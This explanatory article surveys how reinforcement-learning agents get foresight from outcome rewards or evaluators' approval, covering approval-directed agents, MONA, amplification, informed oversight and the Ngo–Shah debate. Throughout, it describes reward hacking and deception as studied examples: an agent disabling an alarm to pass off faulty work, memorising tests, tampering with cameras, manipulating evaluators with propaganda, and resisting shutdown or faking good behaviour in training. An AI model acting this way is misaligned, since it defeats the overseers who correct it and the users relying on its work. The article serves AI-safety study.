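# Where Foresight Lies When AI Agents Are Trained on Evaluators' Judgments

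## What does it mean for foresight to lie in the agent or in the evaluator?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system, called the agent, takes actions and receives a reward, which is a number measuring how good those actions were. Training then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use this method to train language models that answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write software. Much of this work has effects that appear only later. For example, a hurried repair to a program can pass today's checks and break the program next month. Acting well over the long term therefore requires foresight, which training can supply in two ways.

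One way to train an agent is to wait for the consequences of its actions and reward it for the results. The designers then only need to recognise a good result once it has happened. The other way is to have an evaluator (a person, a model or a combination of the two) judge each action by the consequences the evaluator expects. The evaluator then has to predict which actions will lead to good results.

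### Steps, returns and credit

At each step of its interaction with the environment, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

The designer decides how much a single step contains. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, allows an action to be anything from the voltage on a robot's motor to a decision about whether to have lunch. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes two common choices for language models. When a model writes out one solution to a problem, each token (a word or a piece of one) is a step. When it works through a task with tools, a step is a whole turn, meaning everything the model writes before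 the environment responds.

Rewards arrive at different times, and the return adds them up:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the present action, R₂ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, the tenth reward counts for about 39 per cent of what it would if it were immediate. With γ at 0, only R₁ counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic".

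Discounting gives later rewards progressively less weight, but a designer can also exclude all rewards after a certain step, however large they are. The optimization horizon is the number of steps whose rewards influence how training adjusts the present action. Myopic training sets this horizon at one step, so training adjusts each action based only on the reward given to that action.

A long horizon makes it harder to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a later result, a problem called credit assignment. In one set-up that Zhang reports, agents working on a benchmark of software problems averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the only reward is a verdict of success or failure at the end, the training procedure has to spread that one number over every action the agent took. The simplest methods spread it evenly, so in a failed task, a wrong tool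 call at the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions after it.

The Q-function is a finer measure. It gives the expected total of present and future reward from taking a certain action in a certain state and acting well afterwards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a hole of golf in which every stroke has a reward of −1. A drive and a putt therefore earn the same immediate reward, but their Q-values can differ. From the tee, the best play is two drives and a putt, so the driver's value there is −3, while a player who uses only the putter needs six strokes. A related quantity, the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual or best action in the same state, again counting later consequences.

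A golfer with the right Q-values doesn't need to plan ahead. Choosing the stroke with the highest value each time is the best way to play the whole hole, because each value already accounts for the strokes that follow. Evaluator-based training relies on the same principle. If the score for a single action includes a good estimate of its long-run consequences, training can leave out everything that happens afterwards and still produce an agent that acts for the long run.

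Getting the estimate is the hard part. Zhang cautions that a judge's score for a step is a prediction until someone calibrates it against what actually follows from the step or an alternative. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods Zhang audited in full, 32 are meant to handle intermediate steps whose correctness nobody can check directly.

### Two kinds of reward hacking

A reward is a stand-in for what the designers want, and an agent can earn a high reward while doing something they do not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training with short horizons, defines reward hacking as earning high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The paper classifies reward hacks by how many steps they take.

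In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. A coding agent might write a program that recognises each test and returns a memorised answer, or a chatbot might tell users that their mistaken beliefs are right. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires at least two actions together. For instance, an early action can spoil the instrument that will measure a later one.

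Farquhar and colleagues think multi-step hacks are much harder to catch than single-step ones, because there are more possible sequences of actions than single actions and a long sequence can end in situations no human has encountered. Their argument for preferring single-step hacks is pragmatic, though, and depends on the size of the step. A single step that contains a month's work may be as hard to judge as any sequence. They advise shrinking the step to the largest unit the evaluator can assess accurately.

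### Three places where foresight can sit

Foresight can lie in the training procedure, which uses later rewards to reinforce earlier actions. With a long optimization horizon, a reward at step 50 reinforces the choices at step 3 that led to it. Nobody has to know why those choices worked, so the procedure reinforces both brilliant strategies and well-hidden hacks, provided the recorded reward is high. The trained policy reflects these later rewards, so the agent may appear to act with foresight without reasoning about the future, much as the golfer can read off a Q-value.

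The evaluator can hold it instead. Farquhar and colleagues write the objective for this case as a sum of two terms for each action:

rᴵ + rᴬ

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training has a one-step horizon, so it looks only for the action with the highest sum. For the scheme to work as intended, the evaluator must base approval on how good the action seems, not on observing what it led to. Otherwise later results affect the evaluator's score, and the agent again has an incentive to arrange those results.

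Foresight can also lie in a third place, the model's own reasoning at run time, when it considers what might happen and chooses accordingly. Myopic training does not remove this ability. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs, and that agents with a one-step horizon can likewise have policies that work over long stretches. An evaluator who approves of well-laid plans will strengthen planning. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that short training episodes aimed at producing long-term optimization can, like long episodes, make a model more likely to acquire goals that reach beyond the episode. Such goals might motivate it to fake good behaviour during training.

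"Myopic" therefore describes the training, and a myopically trained agent may still look far ahead. It may even know how to carry out a multi-step hack. The one-step horizon removes the reward for setting up such a hack, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't hack if it has acquired a motive elsewhere, such as from earlier training. If foresight lies in the evaluator, the evaluator's predictions shape the training signal, but the agent may also think ahead to some degree.

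### One choice under four kinds of training

An example with invented numbers shows how much this difference can matter. A coding agent finds a fault in a program that an alarm monitors for failures. It has three options: (A) patch the fault quickly, which looks good now but causes trouble later; (B) repair it carefully, which is slow but has a modest later benefit; or (C) disable the alarm. Disabling the alarm brings no immediate benefit, but it lets the agent later deliver faulty work that passes as sound, so the later value is recorded as +10 when it is actually −8.

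| | A: patch quickly | B: repair carefully | C: disable alarm | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward now | 4 | 1 | 0 | |
| Later reward, as recorded | −6 | +2 | +10 | |
| Later value, in truth | −6 | +2 | −8 | |
| True total | −2 | 3 | −8 | B |
| Outcome training: now + recorded later reward | −2 | 3 | 10 | C |
| Immediate reward alone | 4 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Now + evaluator's forecasts of −5, +2, −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | B |
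| Now + forecasts of 0, +2, −1 (cost of A missed) | 4 | 3 | −1 | A |

Training on outcome reward, which is computed from what happened after the agent acted, leads to C. This is a multi-step hack because disabling the alarm and doing the faulty work each gain the agent nothing without the other. Training on immediate reward alone avoids the hack but leads to the careless patch.

Discounting the later reward, as a compromise between these two, never gives the careful repair, B, the highest total. If γ multiplies the later reward, the totals for A, B and C become 4 − 6γ, 1 + 2γ and 10γ. A has the highest total when γ is below one quarter, and C does when γ is above it. The recorded reward for C is wrong, and changing its weight does not correct it.

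The evaluator's forecasts lead the agent to choose B even though they aren't very accurate. The evaluator puts the later harm from C at −1, when it is really −8, but only the order of the totals matters. Given a forecast of +2 for B's later effects, the agent will choose B as long as the evaluator forecasts later effects below −1 for A and below +3 for C. An evaluator with no idea how an agent might exploit a silent alarm can still meet the second condition by seeing no great use in turning the alarm off.

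The last row shows the weakness of relying on the evaluator's foresight. An evaluator who overlooks the quick patch's delayed loss scores it at 4, and training leads the agent to choose A. The loss of 6 arrives later, but with a one-step horizon, training doesn't count it against the action that caused it. The mistake doesn't show up in the training scores, because the agent scored 4, the highest total available, and appears to be doing well. By the definition above, this is a single-step reward hack, even if the agent doesn't intend one. Outcome training would have steered the agent away from A, because the −6 is included in the total whether or not anyone expected it.

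The agent's own reasoning does not change these totals. A model that predicts the −6 still receives 4 for the patch and 3 for the repair. It could warn the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain its action before the evaluator scores it, but note that this can make single-step hacking more likely, since an explanation can also mislead the evaluator.

### Four schemes that rely on an evaluator

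In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect their evaluator to rate most highly on reflection. Farquhar and colleagues cite these agents as a forerunner of their own method.

The first widely used chatbots were trained on human ratings. People compared answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the chatbot trained on that model's scores. In the early systems, as Zhang describes them, an answer was about 500 tokens long and received a single score.

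Process supervision grades the intermediate steps of a piece of work, either alongside its final result or instead of it. The research organisation Ought uses the term more broadly, for any training that judges how the work is done without waiting to see how it turns out. One of its examples is a system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. An outcome-based version trains on eventual returns, so it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based version imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help assess them. A mixed version might imitate human decisions but use an opaque predictor of long-term returns to choose among those that look about equally good in advance.

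The same contrast applies to judgments of any kind of action. An evaluator gives foresight feedback before the consequences are known, and hindsight feedback after seeing real or simulated consequences. Ought favours judging in advance partly because agents can game measures of outcomes, and partly because the outcomes of some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, arrive too late to train on.

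In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum version in which both models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which model gave the most true and useful information. For an agent that acts in the world, where each action depends on the result of the previous one, the paper proposes a separate debate over every action.

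## How can an agent that seeks approval for each action act for the long term?

Christiano's approval-directed agent picks the action it predicts the evaluator would rate most highly after long consideration. The evaluator rarely has to actually rate anything, because the agent works from that prediction (*Approval directed agents*, Arbital's copy of his 2014 essay).

Under this rule, an action's expected consequences affect the agent's choice only through the evaluator's ratings. Christiano says the evaluator should rate one action higher than another if they expect it to turn out better.

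### How single ratings add up to a plan

Suppose an agent playing chess can give up a pawn to open an attack that will take ten moves. An evaluator who foresees the attack rates the sacrifice highly, so the agent makes it. On the next move, the agent estimates ratings for the new position, and the evaluator, still thinking of the attack, favours the move that continues it. The agent therefore carries out a ten-move plan without any reward for winning. But it continues the plan only as long as the evaluator supports it. If the evaluator would no longer understand the plan at move four, the agent abandons the attack there and is left a pawn down.

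The forum comment *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In the comment's terms, AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move the network suggests immediately. Its short-term preference "on reflection" is the move it favours after a great deal of search. This preference concerns only the next move, but it takes into account everything the search found about later moves. An approval-directed agent needs ratings of this kind, based on the evaluator's long consideration instead of a search.

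### The limit set by the weaker party

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the evaluator, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano again uses chess as an example. The agent plays moves that its evaluator would think are good, whereas an ideal agent would play moves that are actually good. If the agent finds a winning queen sacrifice that the evaluator would consider a blunder even after long thought, it doesn't play it. Having a grandmaster as evaluator wouldn't make a weak agent play well either, because the agent has to work out which moves the grandmaster would favour.

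Christiano's main reason for not having the evaluator make the decisions directly is that the rating is hypothetical. One person's judgment can guide many agents at once, and an agent can predict what that person would conclude after hours of thought about a decision that isn't worth hours of anyone's time. The imagined evaluator can also have powerful computers and a staff of assistants. The evaluator can judge smaller steps too, such as which lines of play a chess program explores. If careful judgment guides each of billions of small decisions, Christiano argues, the resulting system can be much smarter than the evaluator.

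In *Act based agents*, a later essay on Arbital, Christiano groups this design with others that serve a user's short-term preferences. Their common drawback, he writes, is that "they only have as much foresight as the user". However, it seems fine to him if the user is somewhat slower than the AI, for example if a person needs a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds.

### The bridge that may collapse

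The evaluator also has to choose a sensible rating scale. Christiano suggests that in simple settings the evaluator can rate the best action 1 and every other action 0. He then describes a case where this goes wrong, in which an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes the evaluator knows for certain whether the bridge will hold.

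The evaluator rates the best action 1 and any other action 0. Taking a detour is better than crossing the bridge only if the bridge will collapse, and the agent thinks the chance of that is 1%. It therefore expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so it drives across. It would do the same at any risk below one half, because a 0-or-1 rating favours the action most likely to be best, no matter how terrible the result would be if that action turned out to be wrong.

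One fix is to make the ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a collapse is 1,000 times as bad as a detour. On a scale from 0 to 1, a safe crossing is then rated 1, a collapse 0, and a detour 0.999, whether or not the bridge would have held.

| Rating rule and action | If the bridge holds (99%) | If it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-or-1: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
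| 0-or-1: detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By stakes: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By stakes: detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The expected rating for crossing is the same under both rules, but the penalty for unnecessary caution falls from a whole point to a thousandth of a point, so the agent now takes the detour. With a 1 per cent risk of collapse, it will do so whenever a collapse would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay.

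Christiano's other repair is to judge the decision by what the agent knew when making it. The evaluator then gives crossing a high rating only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. Christiano recommends both repairs, and notes that they are easier to apply when the evaluator understands what the agent is thinking.

### Does the agent fail gracefully?

Christiano claims that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully" when their designers make mistakes. If an apathetic evaluator rates actions superficially, the agent does half-hearted work and people soon notice. But an agent with the wrong goal has a motive to conceal the problem. *Act based agents* adds that even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they would disapprove of an agent that kills or manipulates them and would like it to ask when in doubt. Christiano also suggests that in high-stakes cases the evaluator should sometimes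 make the agent consult the real person even when the agent's prediction is right, so that it will also ask when its prediction is wrong.

The design also avoids locking in a goal. In a situation nobody planned for, the agent does what the evaluator would favour. It can change its reasoning, or even its evaluator, if the present evaluator approves. How safe this flexibility is depends on how well the evaluator can tell an improvement from a mistake.

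The claim of graceful failure is convincing when the evaluator's errors make the ratings vague or careless. It is weaker when the evaluator rates particular bad actions too highly, because an agent that looks for the highest rating will tend to find them. The same evaluator therefore becomes less safe as the agent's search improves. Suppose an evaluator greatly overrates one possible action in 10,000. An agent that compares ten actions per decision will come across such an action about once in a thousand decisions, but one that compares 100,000 will find at least one almost every time.

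The expectation that people will soon notice is also doubtful. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that training a model to maximise approval directly rewards it for fooling its approver. Such a model might produce ideas that sound convincing but are bad. The problem is obvious if the ideas fail quickly, but if they take a long time to fail, the method can look much better than it is. Christiano's apathetic evaluator is a favourable case because half-hearted work is easy to see.

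Christiano recognised that an agent might seek out overrated actions, so he proposed making its internal decisions approval-directed too. An agent that runs a calculation because it helps to predict a rating already has a small goal. In Christiano's version, the agent runs the calculation because the evaluator would approve of running it. It wouldn't search for errors in the evaluator's ratings, because the evaluator wouldn't approve of that search. The regress of internal decisions stops at the lowest level, where the computer follows its program.

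He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about this, including the worry that the agent still picks whichever action maximises a score. Unless someone specifies the mathematics that would replace maximising, the same problems may return. This is close to the objection that approval is no different from reward.

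Christiano also worries that an imagined evaluator who thought about a question for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He therefore prefers to imagine an evaluator who thinks for a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. That evaluator's ratings are easier to predict, but shorter reflection gives up some of the foresight that longer reflection could provide.

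The designers might also specify the wrong evaluator by accident. If the agent predicted the ratings of some other intelligent being, that being would have reason to approve of whatever looked reasonable to the real evaluator, because otherwise the designers would fix the mistake and end its influence. Christiano thinks a wrong specification would probably fail harmlessly rather than pick out another intelligent being. He is less confident when the agent learns from examples of ratings, since an outsider might, for example, enter false ones.

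### Keeping the evaluator ahead of the agent

Amplification is a way to add foresight without relying on very long reflection. Christiano describes an early version in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one smarter still. To put this into practice, the evaluator consults the agent while rating the agent's own proposals. The designers ask for a real rating only some of the time, and the agent learns to predict the rest. As the agent improves, it helps the evaluator more, which makes the evaluator more capable in later ratings.

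Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training procedure for answering questions. It has four parts, which run in parallel:

1. A person breaks a question into sub-questions, gets an answer to each from the current model and combines them into a final answer. The system records each of the person's decisions.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person.
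3. The imitator and the current model together answer many more questions.
4. The current model trains on these questions and answers, learning to produce by itself what the combination produced.

At first the model's answers are random, so they don't help the person. The model then learns to answer simple questions. With its help, the person can answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. For an approval-directed agent, the person with the model's help would rate proposed actions instead of supplying answers to imitate.

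The paper's main example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Human judgments of the designs may be far from optimal, and data on how such systems turn out arrive only after ten years. A person could ask assistants separately about each design's usefulness, cost and risks. One assistant might forecast usage by correcting the current figures and extrapolating the trend. Another might forecast construction costs by finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The person then weighs the answers, which takes value judgments as well as predictions. This division of labour can be inefficient and still help with training, because the model can learn from ten copies of itself even if they do only 10 per cent better than one.

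But the result is still a forecast. If none of the assistants can tell how a new line will change where people live, dividing the question into parts won't give them the answer.

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five toy problems with exact answers. One was to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To find its place after 32 shuffles, the procedure finds its place after 16, then finds where an item starting there would be after 16 more. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries about how to break problems down, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But a hand-written program answered those queries instead of a person, and none of the problems required a prediction about the world. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the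 experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, explains how amplification should keep the evaluator stronger than the agent it trains. In each round, a team of agents working together forms a much stronger evaluator than one agent alone. Training under that evaluator produces a new agent that is stronger than the old one but weaker than the team.

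Thorough evaluation takes a lot of resources, so the team would audit randomly chosen actions and severely punish any deception it found. If the team audits 1 per cent of actions and its audits always catch deception, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain from getting away with it. If audits catch only half of the deceptions, the penalty must be more than 199 times the gain, and if they catch none, no penalty is large enough.

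### What the agent knows and the evaluator doesn't

Even an evaluator smarter than the agent can miss a deception if the agent has information the evaluator lacks. Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes it as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. Ratings give the right incentive only if the agent cannot predict where they are wrong.

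The bridge example shows why. Suppose the evaluator rates by the stakes, as before, but the agent has noticed a crack that the evaluator hasn't. The agent puts the risk of collapse at 1 per cent, and the evaluator at one in a million. The evaluator will rate crossing at 0.999999 and the detour at 0.999. The agent can predict both ratings, so it drives across, even though its own information favours the detour. A smarter evaluator who didn't know about the crack could make the same mistake.

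In one version of the 2014 proposal, the agent predicts what the evaluator would say if the evaluator understood the current situation, including the crack. But real ratings come from people who may not know about the crack, and an agent trained to predict those ratings can learn to take advantage of what they don't know.

As a remedy, Christiano proposed training the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as the evaluator wants. The FAQ compares this to a meticulous boss grilling an employee about a report. Answering honestly is probably the easiest way to satisfy such a boss, but the FAQ offers no guarantee that the agent's answers will match its actual reasoning. It also lists producing comprehensible descriptions of any kind of reasoning as a major open problem.

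### What became of the proposal

Informed oversight became its own research problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information about the tampering, but a person looking at the predicted images would see only happy humans. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center called the problem central to alignment and said it was difficult because it requires translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

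Christiano also changed his mind about whether designers could get an approval-directed agent by searching among possible systems and testing only their behaviour. In 2014 he doubted it, but he later thought that such a search, including the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, probably could produce one. Farquhar and colleagues have since built on the idea of approval-directed agents in MONA.

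Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, rejects amplification (the "IDA" of the title) as a dead end but thinks approval-direction may have merit. An agent that tries to earn a person's future approval has a reason to manipulate that person. But if the person's present judgment decides between plans, a plan to brainwash them will generally score low. Byrnes compares this to pride in one's honesty. Someone who admires an honest friend may dislike the idea of tricking that friend into praising them, even if the trick would work, because they can already imagine the friend's disapproval.

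Byrnes leaves open two problems that the researcher Abram Demski raised in 2018. An advanced AI might have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for people to inspect, so a learned imitation of a person would have to judge them. That imitation might come to differ from the real person. It would also know only what the person knows, so it couldn't judge a plan based on physics the person had never encountered.

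## Does it matter whether the agent or the evaluator predicts the consequences?

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that good ratings would encourage the same behaviour as rewards for results, so approval-based training would give the evaluator the hard job of prediction for no clear gain in safety. Rohin Shah, who later developed MONA with Farquhar and colleagues, agreed that perfect ratings and perfect rewards favour the same behaviour, but replied that imperfect ones go wrong in different ways.

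### Turning approval into reward

An evaluator gives approval M(s, a) to action a in state s. Ngo pointed out that for any M there is a reward that makes a long-horizon agent choose the actions with the highest approval.

His argument starts from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into a present and a future part:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward for the action, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If chance affects which state follows, the last term is an average over the possibilities. Normally a designer supplies R and training estimates Q. Ngo ran the equation backwards, putting M in the place of Q and solving for the reward:

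R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Suppose a designer uses this R to train a long-horizon agent. M satisfies the Bellman equation for R because Ngo constructed R that way. When γ is below 1, M is also the only solution. Applying the right-hand side of the equation to two candidate Q-functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size. If both were solutions, applying it would leave them unchanged, so the gap between them must be zero. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the full proof. M is therefore the optimal Q-function for R, and a perfectly trained long-horizon agent also picks the action with the highest M.

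In the coding example, the evaluator's approvals were −1 for the quick patch, 3 for the careful repair and −1 for disabling the alarm. Suppose the task ends after one more step, so that γ can safely be 1, and the evaluator's best rating at that second step matches the earlier forecasts of −5, +2 and −1. Subtracting these forecasts from the approvals gives first-step rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the immediate rewards the example began with.

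The formula still works if the evaluator is inconsistent, but it produces a strange reward. Suppose that once the alarm is off, the faulty work fools the evaluator into a rating of +10. The reward for disabling the alarm is then −1 − 10 = −11. The agent would lose 11 points at the first step and get 10 back at the second, so it would still choose the repair. The −11 subtracts in advance what the agent will gain by fooling the evaluator, so nobody could calculate it without already having the approvals for both steps.

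Shah therefore saw little reason to convert approval into reward. Approval already assigns credit, and the conversion forces the agent to work out that credit again. Ngo agreed that a mechanical conversion would make training harder, but he was interested in a long-horizon scheme in which the evaluator could notice that an earlier judgment was wrong and correct for it with a later reward.

Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, added that little about danger follows from the equivalence. An agent could be trained to pick the action with the highest score when every action has a fixed, random score. Ngo's formula gives a reward that makes this behaviour optimal, but there is no reason to expect the agent to seek power.

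A reward can also be converted into approval, since the ideal approval for a given reward is that reward's Q-function. But if the reward is flawed, so is its Q-function. In the coding example, an evaluator who perfectly predicted the recorded rewards would give 10 to disabling the alarm. Moving the prediction to the evaluator helps only if the evaluator predicts what people want rather than what the instruments will show.

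### Do small mistakes stay small?

Shah mainly argued that a small error in a reward can give an agent an incentive to behave catastrophically, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. For example, an agent that earns a point for every berry it collects has reason to gain control of more land and to stop people from switching it off. Researchers call such steps convergent instrumental subgoals because they help with almost any goal. An agent trained on approval has no incentive to take these steps unless the evaluator approves of them.

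Shah gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of racing. A person judging each move wouldn't have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a person handing out rewards would probably have stopped it too, so the example mostly shows the weakness of an automatic score. But he thought people were better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

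Ngo returned to the berry example and supposed that the evaluator approves of actions to the extent that they will lead to more berries. If seizing land leads to more berries, an evaluator who predicts well will approve of it. Shah answered that an evaluator who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo replied that an evaluator who noticed this could equally well take away reward.

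Ngo's answer works for harms the evaluator recognises. It works less well for a step like disabling the alarm, which an evaluator may score low only because it seems pointless. Someone would have to recognise the danger to take away reward.

Mathematics gives Shah's claim some support, but less than it first appears to. Xu shows that if a reward is wrong by at most ε in every state, the resulting Q-values can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100 times the original error when γ is 0.99. Conversely, an error of ε in the Q-values corresponds to an error of at most (1 + γ)ε in the reward, which is less than 2ε. So small errors can grow when training turns rewards into values, and an evaluator who supplies the values directly avoids that growth.

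However, it is harder to get a value right to within ε than a single reward, because the value sums up a long future. An agent can also repeat a small mistake at every step. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied agents that learn with the help of a forecaster of long-run costs. Looking one step ahead is enough if the forecasts are perfect, as with the golfer's Q-values. If they are wrong by ε, an agent with a one-step horizon can lose about γε/(1 − γ) overall, or 99ε when γ is 0.99. Looking k steps ahead before relying on the forecast limits the loss to about γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ), which for ten steps is around 9.5ε. (Both formulas leave out constant factors.)

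*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar trade-off. Relying more on a forecast shortens the horizon and makes learning easier, but a bad forecast then does more damage. These results favour a longer horizon when forecasts are poor. However, they assume that the rewards recorded along the way are correct, and Shah was worried about cases where they aren't.

In the coding example, an error must exceed 11 to make the agent disable the alarm, whether the error is in a recorded reward or in a forecast. The later value is really −8, and the agent will disable the alarm only if that value appears to be above 3.

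The agent itself causes the error in the recorded reward by disabling the alarm, but the evaluator gives the forecast before this happens, so the alarm's later silence can't change it. This supports Shah's side of the argument, provided the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the agent's opportunities.

Ngo also replied that they might. He thought it was misleading to call an error small because it affects few states, since one small flaw in how the evaluator produces approvals can corrupt many of them. Suppose the evaluator judges a program's future health by how often its alarm is likely to sound. It might then forecast +10 for disabling the alarm, so approval-based training would lead to the same choice as outcome training. The evaluator would also overrate deleting a failing test or switching off the error log.

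Turner doubted that many partly independent judgments would fit together into a dangerous plan. The chance of such a plan being approved depends heavily on how independent the evaluator's errors are. Suppose a plan needs four bad steps, and the evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, all four steps get through about once in 160,000 attempts. If all four errors come from a single flaw that the evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of having, the steps get through once in 20. Ngo thought the second case was closer to the truth, because the evaluator asks the same question about every step, namely whether it will lead to a good result.

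Abram Demski came to a similar view of what the dispute depended on. He thought independent noise in a trusted evaluator's answers would be fine, but that it would be a problem if one wrong conclusion about human values influenced many other answers. He didn't know how to build that distinction into a definition of myopic training.

### The burden of prediction

Even if training on approval is safer, an evaluator has to be able to judge what the agent does. Ngo gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its designers needed only a simple rule for deciding who had won. To train it on approval, they would have had to understand the advantages of each move, which he thought would have delayed the program by years or decades. He expected that the evaluator would generally have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more so.

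Shah replied that someone has to predict the long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. He didn't want to leave that prediction to an agent whose idea of a good result might be wrong. Ngo accepted that training for plans lasting years or decades would require the evaluator to make some predictions. But he expected most training to take place in simulations, where it is easy to see what happens next. After release, an agent could still receive rewards for the effects of what it did a week or a month earlier.

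For tasks beyond human ability, Shah relied on amplification and debate to keep the evaluator ahead of the agent. Ngo also thought amplification was important, but he didn't see why the stronger evaluator should give approvals rather than rewards. He said he would view myopic training more favorably if long-term credit assignment proved to be a major bottleneck. The long software tasks that Zhang describes make such a bottleneck more plausible than it was in 2020.

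Weak prediction can make an agent much less likely to behave as intended, even in a toy problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a 2026 paper, used a simulated grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches. With a perfect evaluator, the agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. With the best of the calibrated learned evaluators, it never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

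Ngo also doubted that an evaluator could predict well enough to be useful without becoming open to manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes bestselling novels and receives approval for one paragraph at a time. It plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the evaluator has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the evaluator reads the propaganda in advance, finds it persuasive and approves of the paragraph that leads to it.

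A vaguer prediction might protect the evaluator, but Ngo thought it would also make the approvals much less useful. An evaluator overseeing a rocket's design may have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need. Ngo argued that engineering usually depends more on exact details than persuasion does, so predictions detailed enough to design the rocket would also be detailed enough to transmit the propaganda.

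The comparison isn't very convincing, because an evaluator can check a prediction about a bolt without being exposed to an argument designed to change their mind. But the trade-off is real. *Open Problems in Myopia* notes that an evaluator can't judge an action without learning something about it, and that whatever they learn affects their state of mind. If they avoid reading the propaganda, they are worse at predicting the novel's effects. If they reject whatever they can't assess, the agent can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

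Hubinger thought Ngo's argument didn't apply to training by imitation. The evaluator produces their own answer, and training measures how far the model's answer is from it. Nobody judges the model's answer by its consequences, so training doesn't reward persuasiveness. Ngo found this reasonable but doubted imitation could compete with other methods.

### Waiting for the reply to the email

One compromise is to let the evaluator see what happened before giving approval. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and explained the alternatives using the example of an agent that sends an email.

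Under myopic training, the evaluator must rate the email when the agent sends it. Under ordinary long-horizon training, the evaluator can give the email a reward of 0, then reward or penalise the agent when the reply arrives. Credit assignment passes that later reward back to the email. Under semi-myopia, the evaluator reads the reply before rating the email. As in myopic training, the training procedure adjusts each action based only on that action's own rating, but the rating now reflects actual consequences.

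Shah had raised this possibility to show that myopic training need not deprive the evaluator of information. Most reinforcement learning systems already use rewards only after the agent has finished a sequence of actions, so the evaluator could wait until then to give them. Ngo agreed that this would help, since it is easier to judge a speech after hearing how the audience reacted, or a company idea after someone has tried it. Later events can also help an evaluator judge an agent's intentions. If the agent changes its plan sharply when the evaluator starts paying more attention, the original plan was probably manipulative.

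But he argued that nobody could claim this benefit and also claim that myopia prevents long manipulative plans. Suppose the agent's first ten actions together mislead the evaluator into thinking that the eleventh state is wonderful. An evaluator who looks back from that state will assign credit to all ten by approving of them, and training will reinforce them just as if the agent had received a large reward at the end. Shah accepted that if the worry is manipulation over a certain number of actions, the evaluator shouldn't wait that many actions before judging.

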